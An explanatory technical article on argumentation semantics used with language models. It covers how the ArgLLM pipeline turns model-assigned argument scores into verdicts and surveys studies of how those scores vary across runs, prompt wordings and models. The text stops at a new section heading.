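# Stability of argumentation verdicts when language models score the arguments

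## How a model's scores become a verdict

Computational argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that treats a dispute as a set of arguments, records which arguments count against which others, and applies a fixed formal rule to determine what a reasoner should accept. It developed in the early 1990s as a way to reason from incomplete or conflicting information, and engineers have used it to compare design options. More recently, researchers have combined it with large language models, the programs behind chat assistants. The language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a numerical score for strength. The formal rule then turns the scores into a verdict, such as "true" or "false" for a factual claim, or "permitted" or "not permitted" for an action.

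Letting a formal rule decide is appealing because the decision can be explained. A language model that answers a question outright can give reasons for its answer, but those reasons may not have produced it. A formal rule bases its decision on the listed arguments and their scores, so anyone who doubts the decision can redo the calculation. The scores themselves can vary, however. An argument rated 0.90 may get 0.80 when the same model is asked again, the request is reworded, or a different model does the scoring. Whether the difference changes the decision depends on how the rule combines the scores and how close the case is.

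### Argument graphs and base scores

An argument graph is a set of arguments with links between them. Much of the field builds on the version in Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). Every link in Dung's graphs is an attack, and only an argument's links to other arguments matter, not its inner structure. Many later graphs add support links and give each argument a base score, a number from 0 to 1 for its strength before counting its attackers and supporters.

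The theory does not specify where base scores come from. Potyka (2018), in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)*, mentions the reputation of an argument's source, the source's past success rate and, for arguments on social media, the number of likes. In the systems discussed here, a language model supplies the base scores.

The fixed rule that turns a graph into a result is called a semantics, and there are two families. An extension semantics sorts the arguments into those a reasoner may accept and those they may not. A gradual semantics gives every argument a final strength from 0 to 1 that takes its attackers and supporters into account. The verdict is the decision the system bases on this result, for example "permitted" when the claim's final strength exceeds 0.5.

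### Grounded and preferred semantics

Dung illustrates his theory with a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first speaker argues that negotiation is impossible because the other government does not recognise his own (argument A). The second replies that neither government recognises the other (B). The first then adds that the other government is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognise it (C). A and B attack each other, since each speaker blames the other's government. C attacks B, and nothing attacks C.

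Grounded semantics is the cautious rule, which accepts only what a reasoner can defend starting from unattacked arguments. *An introduction to argumentation semantics* (Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, 2011) describes how to find the result by hand, in rounds. Each round accepts every argument that no remaining argument attacks, rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks, and sets both groups aside. When a round settles nothing new, any remaining arguments are undecided. In the quarrel, the first round accepts C and rejects B. B was A's only attacker, so the second round accepts A, and the grounded result is the set {A, C}.

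Preferred semantics is defined in terms of admissible sets of arguments. A set is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. It defends an argument if every attacker of that argument is attacked by some member of the set. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible, and an admissible set is preferred if no larger admissible set contains it. The quarrel has exactly one preferred set, {A, C}, so the two semantics agree here.

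Grounded and preferred semantics give different results if the attack from C on B disappears, for example because the charge of terrorism is irrelevant to recognition. Grounded semantics still accepts C, which has no attacker, but leaves A and B undecided because they attack each other and nothing breaks the tie. Preferred semantics returns two sets, {A, C} and {B, C}. A system that must act on A then needs a further rule, such as accepting an argument only if it belongs to every preferred set, or accepting it if it belongs to at least one. Baroni and colleagues treat this choice as a separate, nontrivial step.

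Dung proved that every graph has at least one preferred set. The grounded result is unique, though it can be empty. In a ring of three arguments where each attacks the next, neither semantics accepts any argument.

These definitions don't include base scores or support links. A designer who wants scores to affect the verdict has to add a rule that uses them to determine which attacks succeed, and the quarrel suggests how much losing a single attack can matter. When Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2018) proposed the Euler-based semantics, one of the gradual rules below, they knew of no extension semantics for graphs with both base scores and supports.

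### Three gradual semantics

Most gradual semantics work in two steps, which *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) sets out side by side. An aggregation step reduces an argument's attackers and supporters to one number, which is positive when support prevails and negative when attack prevails. An influence step then uses that number to raise or lower the argument's score from its base score.

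The argument under evaluation has base score w. Its supporters have final strengths s₁, s₂, …, and its attackers have final strengths t₁, t₂, …. The aggregate is written a, and e is the constant 2.718…, the base of the natural logarithm.

| Semantics | Aggregation step: a = | Influence step: final strength = |
|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | (1 − t₁)(1 − t₂)… − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)… | w + (1 − w)·a if a ≥ 0; w + w·a if a < 0 |
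| Quadratic energy | (s₁ + s₂ + …) − (t₁ + t₂ + …) | w + (1 − w)·h(a) if a ≥ 0; w − w·h(−a) if a < 0; where h(x) = x²/(1 + x²) |
| Euler-based | (s₁ + s₂ + …) − (t₁ + t₂ + …) | 1 − (1 − w²)/(1 + w·eᵃ) |

DF-QuAD stands for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". For each side, its aggregation step subtracts each argument's strength from 1 and multiplies the results. A side with no arguments has a product of 1. Two supporters of strength 0.5 give a product of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so their combined support is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Combined support can't exceed 1, however many supporters there are. The influence step then moves the argument's score in proportion to the aggregate. An aggregate of 0.2 moves it a fifth of the way from its base score to 1, and an aggregate of −0.2 moves it a fifth of the way from its base score to 0.

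DF-QuAD is called "discontinuity-free" because Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016), in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, wanted to remove sudden jumps in strength. Under an earlier rule for comparing engineering designs, an option with very strong attackers and no supporter could have a strength of 0, then jump to a fairly high value when somebody added a single very weak supporter. Rago and colleagues note that such jumps may suit some applications. They would be awkward where the input scores fluctuate, and DF-QuAD does not have them. The final strength can still cross a cut-off, however, and the verdict then changes abruptly even though the strength does not.

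Potyka's quadratic energy adds strengths instead of multiplying shortfalls, so its aggregate can grow well past 1. The function h keeps the result below 1, turning an aggregate of 1 into 0.5 and 3 into 0.9. Because h squares its input, it shrinks small aggregates almost to zero, turning 0.1 into about 0.01.

The Euler-based semantics starts from the same sum and applies an exponential curve. Enough support can bring an argument's score arbitrarily close to 1, but no amount of attack can bring it below w², which is 0.25 for an argument that starts at 0.5. Potyka counts this unequal treatment of attack and support as a drawback, and quadratic energy does not have it.

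All three semantics leave an argument at its base score when it has no attackers or supporters, or when its attackers and supporters have exactly matching strengths. (Kampik and colleagues call the first property "stability", which is unrelated to whether a verdict stays the same on a second run.) The calculation starts with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters, whose final strengths are their base scores, and works towards the claim. Potyka shows that one pass is enough if the graph has no cycles. With cycles, the values may never settle.

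These shared properties also make the cut-off of 0.5 easy to interpret. If a claim starts at 0.5, its final strength exceeds 0.5 exactly when the aggregate is positive. The verdict then depends only on which side is stronger in the aggregate, and the influence step affects only how far the strength moves from 0.5.

### The ArgLLM pipeline

ArgLLM, short for "argumentative large language model", is the system that most directly combines these rules with a language model. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2025) present it in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*. It takes four steps to judge whether a claim is true or false.

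The language model first generates one short argument that supports the claim and, from a separate prompt, one that attacks it. It may answer "N/A" to either prompt if it finds no convincing argument. In the shallow version, the graph contains the claim, one supporter and one attacker. In the deeper version, the model also writes a supporter and an attacker for each of those two arguments, for a total of seven arguments including the claim. The graph is always a tree, so it has no cycles.

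A separate prompt then asks the model, in the role of an analyst, how confident it is, from 0% to 100%, that the argument makes a compelling case for or against the statement it addresses. The model must consider both how well the argument supports or refutes the statement and how correct, accurate and truthful the argument is. The score therefore combines relevance and truth, and a model that weighs the two differently on different occasions will return different scores. Dividing the percentage by 100 gives the argument's base score. For the claim itself, the system either assumes a neutral base score of 0.5 or asks the model for its confidence in the same way.

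A gradual semantics (DF-QuAD in the main experiments) then computes the claim's final strength. The system returns "true" if that strength is above 0.5 and "false" otherwise. Freedman and colleagues chose 0.5 because it suited the task and did not tune it.

Their own example is the claim that Spain once banned the works of the astronomer Kepler. The model scored the supporting argument at 0.85 and the attacking argument at 0.70. The claim's final strength was 0.75, so the verdict was "true". DF-QuAD would give only 0.575 if the claim started at a neutral 0.5, because the two scores produce an aggregate of 0.15. The printed 0.75 fits a starting strength of about 0.71, which means most of the final strength was there before the arguments had any effect.

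The accuracy figures support the same conclusion. In the extended version of the paper, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) tested seven language models on three sets of 500 claims, drawn from common misconceptions, questions that need several steps of reasoning, and medical examinations. When the model also scored the claim, accuracy was close to that of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, reached 0.81 on the misconceptions, against 0.79 for chain-of-thought, and 0.71 on the medical claims, against 0.72. When the claim started at 0.5, so that only the generated arguments determined the verdict, the shallow version with the same model reached 0.74 on the misconceptions and 0.62 on the medical claims.

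Only the last two steps, computing the strength and comparing it with the cut-off, are deterministic. Given the same graph and base scores, a gradual semantics always returns the same final strength. The generation and scoring steps can vary between runs because Freedman and colleagues ran all their models at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each next word, and at this setting the same prompt can produce a different argument or percentage. The paper rightly describes ArgLLM's explanations as faithful, because the verdict follows from the graph shown. But this faithfulness applies only within a single run, and a second run may produce a different graph and verdict with an equally faithful explanation.

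### A running example

In this illustration, a hospital provides its patients with a medical chat assistant, and a man waiting for a liver transplant tells it that he has started drinking again. May the assistant tell his transplant team without his consent? The scores below are invented, and the case is deliberately close.

| Argument | Role | Base score |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant may disclose the drinking without consent | claim | 0.50 |
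| P1: The team cannot judge the risk of the operation without knowing about the drinking | supports | 0.90 |
| P2: Livers are scarce, and other patients on the list have a stake in who receives one | supports | 0.60 |
| N1: The patient spoke in confidence, and disclosure would break that confidence | attacks | 0.80 |
| N2: Patients who expect disclosure will hide their drinking and receive worse care | attacks | 0.75 |

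None of the four arguments has attackers or supporters of its own, so each enters the calculation at its base score.

DF-QuAD multiplies together one minus each argument's score, which gives 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 for the attackers and 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04 for the supporters. The difference is 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01, slightly in favour of disclosure, and the claim's score becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505.

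For the other two semantics, the supporters add up to 1.50 and the attackers to 1.55, so the aggregate is −0.05. Under quadratic energy, h(0.05) is about 0.0025, and the claim moves to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.0025, or about 0.499. Under the Euler-based semantics, e to the power −0.05 is about 0.951, and the claim moves to 1 − 0.75/(1 + 0.5 × 0.951), or about 0.492.

| Semantics | Aggregate | Final strength of the claim | Verdict |
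|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.01 | 0.505 | permitted |
| Quadratic energy | −0.05 | about 0.499 | not permitted |
| Euler-based | −0.05 | about 0.492 | not permitted |

DF-QuAD permits the disclosure and the other two rules do not, although the arguments and scores are identical. They differ because of how they treat the supporter scored 0.90. DF-QuAD multiplies each argument's shortfall from 1, so this supporter's shortfall of 0.10 makes the whole product small and the combined support strong. The other two rules add the scores, so the same argument contributes only 0.90. The two fairly strong attackers therefore outweigh one very strong and one middling supporter when the scores are added, but narrowly fail to when the shortfalls are multiplied.

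This kind of disagreement cannot arise in the smallest ArgLLM graphs. With one supporter, one attacker and a neutral claim, both aggregation steps reduce to the supporter's score minus the attacker's, so all three semantics return "true" exactly when the supporter scores higher. The extended version of the paper lists accuracy for this set-up under DF-QuAD and quadratic energy, and the two columns match for every model and every set of claims. The choice of semantics begins to matter once a side has more than one argument, the graph has a second layer, or the claim has a base score other than 0.5.

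### Noise, flips and margins

Score noise is variation in one argument's base score that no change in the argument's content explains. For example, P1 might drop from 0.90 to 0.85 when nothing about the case has changed. If P1 drops because the assistant learns that the patient had a single drink at a wedding, the lower score is a response to new information and does not count as noise.

The noise has three sources. Run noise comes from giving the same model the same prompt again, wording noise from rephrasing the prompt or the argument without changing its meaning, and model noise from using a different model to score. Freedman and colleagues saw the effects of wording while choosing their prompts. They tested nine combinations of a prompt for writing arguments and a prompt for scoring them, on 200 claims from each of two sets. When the model also scored the claim, average accuracy ranged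 from 0.591 to 0.675. Some of that spread may come from the arguments, which changed along with the prompts. The spread also doesn't show how many individual verdicts changed, since two prompts can be equally accurate but produce errors on different claims.

A flip is a change of verdict when the same case is scored again. Suppose a second run of the medical example returns 0.85 for P1 and repeats the other scores. The supporters now leave 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.06 and the attackers leave 0.05, so the DF-QuAD aggregate falls to −0.01 and the final strength falls to 0.495. This changes the verdict on disclosure from permissible to impermissible. Under quadratic energy and the Euler-based semantics, the verdict is impermissible on both runs. The flip probability of a case is the chance that a fresh sample of scores gives a different verdict from the average scores.

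Whether noise of a given size flips the verdict depends on the margin, which is the gap between the two sides that the noise must overcome. For a claim that starts at 0.5, the margin is the size of the aggregate, which in the medical example is 0.01 under DF-QuAD and 0.05 under the other two. A product and a sum respond differently to the same change in a score, so the smaller margin does not mean that DF-QuAD is five times as fragile here.

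If the model also scores the claim, noise in that score can change the verdict too. If the claim in the medical example had started at 0.52 instead of 0.50, its final strength would have been about 0.525 under DF-QuAD, 0.519 under quadratic energy and 0.512 under the Euler-based semantics, and all three verdicts would have been "permitted".

Freedman and colleagues present the influence of base scores on the verdict as a virtue, which it is for their purpose of letting users contest a decision. They prove that under DF-QuAD, raising the base score of an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's final strength. In one of their examples, a user spots a fallacy in an attacking argument and cuts its score from 0.9 to 0.5, which corrects the verdict from "false" to "true". The same drop would have the same effect on the claim if it were noise, caused only by the model happening to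 answer differently.

The graph can also change between runs. A model that writes new arguments for each run may find a better objection, miss one it found before, or answer "N/A" and leave one side empty. If a model also decides which arguments attack which, the links can change too. These changes can alter a verdict more than a shift in one score can, but they raise the separate question of whether the two runs considered the same case. Unless stated otherwise, the arguments and links below stay fixed and only the scores vary.

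## Measurements of how much the scores vary

A gradual semantics requires a number for every argument, but several studies that scored the same material more than once recorded coarser results. These were either a model's labels, such as "argument A is stronger" or "this reply changes my view", or rankings built from many labels. Agreement on labels or rankings is limited evidence that verdicts will agree, because two models can put the arguments in the same order and still produce opposite verdicts.

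In the transplant case, the order from strongest to weakest is P1 (0.90), N1 (0.80), N2 (0.75) and P2 (0.60). Suppose a second model keeps that order but returns 0.90, 0.85, 0.84 and 0.80. The supporters' scores then add up to 1.70 and the attackers' to 1.69, so the aggregate under quadratic energy and the Euler-based semantics moves from −0.05 to 0.01. The verdict changes from "not permitted" to "permitted", even though the two models' rankings agree perfectly. Conversely, if N1 and N2 trade scores, the ranking changes but the final strength does not, since both attack the claim directly.

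Raw agreement, the share of items on which two sets of labels match, can also be misleading. Two runs that each answered "yes" to a random 80% of questions would match on about 68% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa (for two sets of labels), Fleiss' kappa (for several) and Krippendorff's alpha correct for chance agreement. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

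### Running the same prompt again

ChangeMyView is a forum on Reddit where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and mark the replies that changed their minds. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) uses 3,016 pairs of replies from the forum, each with one reply that changed the poster's mind and one that did not. Eight models played the poster and answered "true" or "false" to whether each reply had changed their view. Each model judged all the replies three times, with different random seeds and a temperature of 0.1.

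Fleiss' kappa was between 0.739 and 0.900 for seven of the models and 0.438 for the eighth, MiniMax-M2.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave 94.5% of replies the same label in all three runs, GPT-5.5 89.8%, GLM-4.7 81.5% and MiniMax-M2.5 58.5%. Chen and colleagues regard run noise as negligible for every model except MiniMax-M2.5, which is fair for their own conclusions because those rest on thousands of replies. A system that decides a single patient's case cannot average out this noise, and GPT-5.5 gave about one reply in ten more than one label across three runs.

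These changes are notable because sampling at a temperature of 0.1 involves little randomness. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises the odds between two possible answers to the tenth power. A model that would answer "true" 60% of the time at temperature 1 does so about 98% of the time at 0.1, while one that starts at 52% only reaches 69%. So when a model answers immediately, the labels that still change are mostly those for which the two answers were almost equally likely. When a model reasons at length first, random sampling has more opportunities to affect the answer. GPT-5.5, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.5, the three least stable models, can all reason this way, which may be why they vary more, though the experiment did not isolate that cause.

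Stability also does not indicate accuracy. GPT-4o mini was the most repeatable of the eight models but agreed least with the human posters (a Cohen's kappa of 0.079). GPT-5.5 agreed with them most (0.178) but was among the less repeatable models.

Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, used a higher temperature, 1, and asked models to compare arguments. They formed 13,952 pairs from 1,271 short arguments on 20 debate topics. Twelve open-weight models, with 7 billion to 104 billion parameters, judged which argument in each pair was stronger, answering "A", "B" or "Tie". The models gave separate answers for logical quality, rhetorical quality and dialectical quality (how well an argument helps to resolve a disagreement). Ocampo et al. used three prompts and ran each of the 36 combinations of model and prompt three times.

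The paper describes the labels as stable, with differences in at most 7.75% of cases. But that percentage counts only the pairs that received all three possible labels in three runs. Even a model that picked labels at random would do this for just 22% of pairs. Many more pairs had two matching labels and one that differed:

| Model and prompt | Same label in all three runs | Two labels | Three labels | Krippendorff's alpha |
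|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, no examples | 95.10% | 4.90% | 0.00% | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, no examples | 91.34% | 8.66% | 0.00% | 0.90 |
| Command-R-104B, no examples | 75.74% | 23.34% | 0.92% | 0.67 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, worked examples | 47.30% | 45.72% | 6.98% | 0.39 |
| Mistral-22B, worked examples | 35.12% | 57.14% | 7.75% | 0.16 |

For Mistral-22B with worked examples, about 65% of pairs changed label at least once, and two runs picked at random would disagree on about 46% of pairs. For Llama-70B without examples, two random runs would disagree on only about 3%, so the variation between runs depends heavily on the model.

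At the other extreme, 17 of the 36 combinations have no changes. This is surprising at temperature 1, because a model that gave its favoured label 99.9% of the time would still change its label on about 42 of the 13,952 pairs over three runs. The averages for Olmo2-32B with worked examples are odder still. Across the three kinds of quality, a mean of 2,642 pairs changed label, with a standard deviation of 4,576, which is possible only if 7,926 pairs (57%) changed for one kind and none for the other two. A difference in how the software ran the trials, such as restarting each run from the same random seed, seems a likelier explanation than the model's own behaviour. The perfect scores are therefore poor evidence of stability, and the combinations that did vary are more informative.

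Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical output either. The model then always takes the most probable next word, but computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order of the steps. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. A server that handles many users' requests together may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. These tiny differences can determine whether the model writes "80" or "85" when the two are almost equally probable. If a word changes early in a chain of reasoning, all later words also depend on different text.

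### Changing the prompt

Ocampo and colleagues directly compare run noise with the effect of the prompt. Their simplest prompt only asks which argument is stronger. A second adds three solved examples from the same topic, and a third lists criteria, such as whether the premises are relevant and sufficient. For Llama-70B, the simplest prompt and the prompt with examples led to the same label on 84.45% of pairs, so the label changed on about 16%, compared with about 3% between two runs of the simplest prompt. The 16% may be too low for this comparison, because it is based on the majority label of three runs, which smooths out some run noise. But solved examples also give the model information about what counts as a better argument, so wording alone does not explain the effect.

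The order of the arguments can also affect a model's label. Mistral-22B and Olmo2-7B tended to answer "B", the second argument, regardless of the prompt or the kind of quality they were judging. Scoring arguments one at a time, as ArgLLM does, avoids this bias.

Chen and colleagues found a larger effect when they changed the model's point of view. In one prompt, the model plays the poster and decides whether the reply changed "its" view. In the other, it acts as an outside observer and predicts whether the reply changed the poster's view. The prompts are otherwise nearly identical. All eight models answered "true" less often as observers, but the size of the drop varied widely. GLM-4.7 gave the same label from both points of view for 90% of replies, about as often as two of its runs agree under a single prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave the same label for only 41%. Its error rates imply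 that it answered "true" for about 80% of replies as the poster and about 20% as an observer.

Whether this counts as wording noise is debatable, since predicting someone else's reaction is a different task from reporting one's own. But both versions concern the same recorded fact, and a prompt designer could easily treat "is this argument compelling?" and "would a reader find this argument compelling?" as interchangeable. Almost all of Gemini's changes were also from "true" to "false". Repeating either prompt many times and averaging the answers would neither reveal nor remove such a shift.

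In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) collected numerical ratings, which are closer to base scores. They repeated four experiments on political opinion with ten models from five families. In two of the experiments, the model rated an argument for a policy and an argument against it on a scale from 1 to 7. They then subtracted the average rating of the opposing argument from that of the supporting one. In ArgLLM's smallest graph, the same difference between the supporter's and attacker's scores determines the verdict when the claim is neutral.

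One of these experiments concerns tax cuts and an education bill. The arguments about each policy stay the same in all ten conditions, and only the surrounding text changes: how divided the parties are, whether the issue affects the reader personally, and which party endorses the proposal. A party's endorsement does not make an argument for a bill stronger, though it may be a reason to support the bill. The difference between the two ratings nonetheless varied considerably with the surrounding text for most models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku or Mistral Small 4. Run noise is unlikely to explain large movements, because the design called for 44 to 53 answers per condition. If single ratings had a standard deviation of one point, the average of 45 of them would have a standard error of only 0.15.

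The other experiment changes the arguments themselves, pairing strong and weak ones about oil drilling and about the DREAM Act, an immigration bill. A reliable scorer should favour the supporting side when a strong supporting argument is paired with a weak opposing one. On drilling, only o3-mini and Mistral Small 4 came close to the expected pattern, and on the DREAM Act only Gemini 2.0 Flash did. Many of the models thus responded to irrelevant context but did not respond reliably to differences in argument strength. The "strong" and "weak" categories come from the original experiment with human participants, so some of the mismatch may arise because models and people disagree about what makes an argument strong.

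The models' ratings also matched their own opinions of the policies only imperfectly. Kendall's tau compares two orderings and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Across conditions, tau between a model's support for the policy and its difference in ratings ranged from 0.377 to 0.765 in the drilling and immigration experiment, and from 0.192 to 0.66 in the tax and education experiment. For the human participants it was 0.788 and 0.904. A verdict that a semantics computed from one of these models' ratings could easily differ from the answer the model would give when asked directly.

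The models did not always give a rating. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mixtral 8x7B left out more than 10% of the answers in at least one condition of each of the two rating experiments. In the drilling and immigration experiment, several models mostly declined to give ratings when the prompt contained no arguments or party positions. A system that depends on scores needs a rule for missing ones, because dropping an unscored argument can weaken one side of the graph as much as scoring it zero would.

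### Changing the model

Switching models usually changed more labels than running the same model again. In the persuasion data of Chen and colleagues, Cohen's kappa between two different models ranged from 0.190 to 0.548, while seven of the models had kappas of 0.739 to 0.900 across their own runs. MiniMax-M2.5 varied so much between runs that its kappa with itself, 0.438, was lower than the kappa between Qwen2.5-72B and GLM-4.7.

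The error rates suggest that the lowest kappa, 0.190 between GLM-4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, mainly reflects GLM being stricter, not near-total disagreement about which arguments persuade. Half of the replies had really changed the poster's mind, so the error rates imply that Gemini answered "true" about 80% of the time and GLM about 33%. With rates that far apart, the two models must disagree on at least 47% of replies, and kappa cannot exceed about 0.22. They disagreed on about 49%, so GLM accepted almost no reply that Gemini rejected.

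Scoring all the arguments more strictly affects a verdict differently from reordering them. Suppose a stricter model lowers all four scores in the transplant case by the same amount d. Quadratic energy and the Euler-based semantics add the scores on each side, and each side has two arguments, so the shifts cancel and the aggregate stays at −0.05. Under DF-QuAD, the aggregate becomes 0.01 − 0.05d, which remains positive until d reaches 0.2. With two supporters and one attacker, the same shift lowers the aggregate under the first two semantics by d, so a claim accepted with a lenient model's scores could be rejected with a strict model's scores.

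Pairwise comparisons don't show how strict a judge is, because a strict judge and a lenient one can both prefer argument A to argument B. They show only disagreement about the order. Ocampo and colleagues measured this disagreement by converting each language model's labels into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for turning the results of contests into strengths. It gives argument i a strength γᵢ and assumes that i beats j with probability γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ). An argument with strength 3 should win three out of four comparisons with an argument of strength 1. Multiplying every strength by ten leaves the predictions unchanged, because only the ratios matter.

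The next table uses Llama-70B with worked examples as the reference because it matched human judgments best. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The error figures imply that the scores have a standard deviation of about 1, so the last column is in standard deviations.

| Compared with Llama-70B, worked examples | Correlation of scores | Average difference per argument |
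|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, no examples | 0.892 | 0.34 |
| Llama-70B, list of criteria | 0.857 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, worked examples | 0.819 | 0.46 |
| Command-R-104B, worked examples | 0.624 | 0.67 |
| Olmo2-32B, worked examples | 0.605 | 0.70 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, worked examples | 0.509 | 0.78 |
| Mistral-22B, worked examples | 0.062 | 1.09 |

Two unrelated sets of scores would differ by about 1.13 on average, so Mistral-22B's scores are almost unrelated to the reference. Qwen2.5-72B's scores are much closer, and replacing Llama with it reduces agreement only slightly more than changing Llama's prompt does. Because agreement depends so much on the choice of second model, a single figure for model noise is hard to justify.

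Agreement on labels would have ranked some models differently. Without examples, Mistral-7B matched the reference on only 26% of labels, yet its scores correlated with the reference at 0.521. Mistral-22B, also without examples, matched on 43% of labels, and its correlation was −0.050. A model that keeps answering "B" will often match by luck, but its labels contain little information about which arguments are strong. (The paper's kappa values need care for a related reason. Its random baseline has a kappa of 0.286, where a kappa with the usual correction for chance would be close to 0, so the percentages are easier to interpret.)

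Bradley–Terry scores cannot serve directly as base scores because they have no fixed zero or maximum. A designer would have to choose how to map them onto the range from 0 to 1. A mapping that spreads the scores widely and one that squeezes them together would preserve the same ranking, but the transplant example shows that the difference in spacing can change the verdict.

A model from the same company is no safer as a substitute than one from a different company. Pate and colleagues tested two models from each of five families, one designed to reason before answering and one that was not. Among the families where both models answered often enough to compare, only the two Mistral models consistently behaved alike across the experiments. The reasoning models did not behave much like one another either.

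### Other ways to obtain a score

ArgLLM prompts the model directly for a percentage. Some less direct methods estimate confidence from how much a model's answers vary when it generates several. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compared direct prompting with three of these methods inside ArgLLM. Each of the three generates ten samples and uses a separate language model to check whether the samples imply one another.

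- Semantic entropy groups samples with the same meaning and measures how widely the probability is spread over the groups.
- Eccentricity places the samples in an abstract space according to their similarity and measures how far they lie from their common centre.
- LUQ, short for "long-text uncertainty quantification", compares how strongly the samples imply and contradict one another, and averages the result over all pairs.

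All three treat consistency as confidence, which is not the same as the strength of an argument. A model may produce a familiar but weak objection in nearly the same words every time, and an original, strong one only once. Direct prompting is aimed at argument strength, but the prompt also influences the scores. Its instruction to "err on the side of caution and output moderate probabilities" when the model is not completely sure may draw scores towards the middle of the scale and bring the two sides closer together.

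The experiment covered three small models, three sets of 500 claims, two graph depths and two ways of setting the claim's base score, or 36 configurations in total. The table gives the accuracy for the shallow graph with a neutral claim. Semantic entropy requires the model's internal probabilities, which were not available for GPT-4o mini.

| Model | Claims | Direct prompting | Semantic entropy | Eccentricity | LUQ |
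|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | misconceptions | 0.626 | 0.604 | 0.514 | 0.556 |
| Llama 3.1 | multi-step reasoning | 0.594 | 0.574 | 0.530 | 0.622 |
| Llama 3.1 | medical | 0.594 | 0.548 | 0.484 | 0.578 |
| Gemma 2 | misconceptions | 0.682 | 0.516 | 0.504 | 0.560 |
| Gemma 2 | multi-step reasoning | 0.656 | 0.466 | 0.464 | 0.526 |
| Gemma 2 | medical | 0.596 | 0.518 | 0.534 | 0.566 |
| GPT-4o mini | misconceptions | 0.748 | – | 0.512 | 0.610 |
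| GPT-4o mini | multi-step reasoning | 0.646 | – | 0.548 | 0.610 |
| GPT-4o mini | medical | 0.638 | – | 0.528 | 0.546 |

With GPT-4o mini on the misconceptions, the choice of scoring method changed accuracy by up to 24 percentage points. The gap narrowed when the model also scored the claim directly, with accuracies of 0.816 for direct prompting, 0.780 for LUQ and 0.722 for eccentricity. This fits the original ArgLLM results, where much of the accuracy came from the claim's own base score.

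Direct prompting was the most accurate method in 25 of the 36 configurations and was never significantly worse than the best method. LUQ was the most accurate in ten, including one tie with direct prompting and all four configurations that combined Llama 3.1 with the multi-step claims. The largest advantage of any method over direct prompting was 2.8 percentage points.

This result may be partly due to how Zhou and colleagues converted the other methods' outputs into base scores. They sorted the raw values into 20 bins with equal numbers of arguments and spread the bins evenly from 0 to 1. This gives some arguments very high scores and others very low ones, even if all are about equally good. It also makes each argument's score depend on the rest of the collection, so adding arguments could change existing scores. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this step probably hurt the competing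 methods.

Another caveat in the paper is that each experiment ran only once, because of the cost. The significance tests repeatedly resample the 500 claims, so they estimate how much the results depend on the choice of claims, but not how much they would change if the model generated and scored the arguments again. The earlier ArgLLM study provides an informal check on the accuracy of direct prompting, because it used the same 500 claims in each set and almost the same prompts. For GPT-4o mini with the shallow graph and a neutral claim, its accuracies were within two percentage points of the figures here on both the misconceptions and the medical claims. However, two runs that are each right on 75% of claims could still give different verdicts on as many as half of them.

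Accuracy also doesn't measure how close the final strengths are to the truth. The Brier score is the average squared distance between a predicted probability and the truth, so lower is better. Zhou and colleagues treated the claim's final strength as the probability. On the medical claims, with the shallow graph and a neutral claim, Gemma 2 with direct prompting had the best accuracy of the four methods but the worst Brier score, 0.297. A system that always answered 0.5 would have scored 0.25. A system with such a poor Brier score could give a wrong verdict a final strength far from the cut-off.

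### Run, wording and model variance

A simple statistical model treats a base score as the sum of four parts: the argument's average score, a deviation due to the model, a deviation due to the wording, and a deviation due to the run. If the deviations are independent, their variances add up:

total variance = model variance + wording variance + run variance

Repeating a prompt and averaging the results reduces only the last term, the run variance. Suppose, for illustration, that the three standard deviations are 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04. The total variance is then 0.0064 + 0.0036 + 0.0016 = 0.0116, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.108. Averaging ten runs divides the run variance by ten but lowers the overall standard deviation only to about 0.101.

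The evidence on labels suggests that run variance is often the smallest of the three, with exceptions such as MiniMax-M2.5 and Mistral-22B. It also suggests that the simple sum needs an extra term for the interaction between prompt and model, since changing the point of view altered 59% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's labels and 10% of GLM-4.7's. To estimate this term, researchers would have to run every argument through every model under every wording, several times each.

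None of these four studies does that for scores between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues come closest, with eight models, two points of view and repeated runs of one of them, but they have only true-or-false labels. Ocampo and colleagues report how prompts and models affect derived scores, but they take a majority vote over the three runs before calculating those scores, which hides much of the run variance. Pate and colleagues' ratings are the nearest to base scores. They show how the surrounding text affects average ratings, and the dozens of individual answers behind each average would also be enough to calculate the run variance.

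## What the mathematics says about gradual semantics

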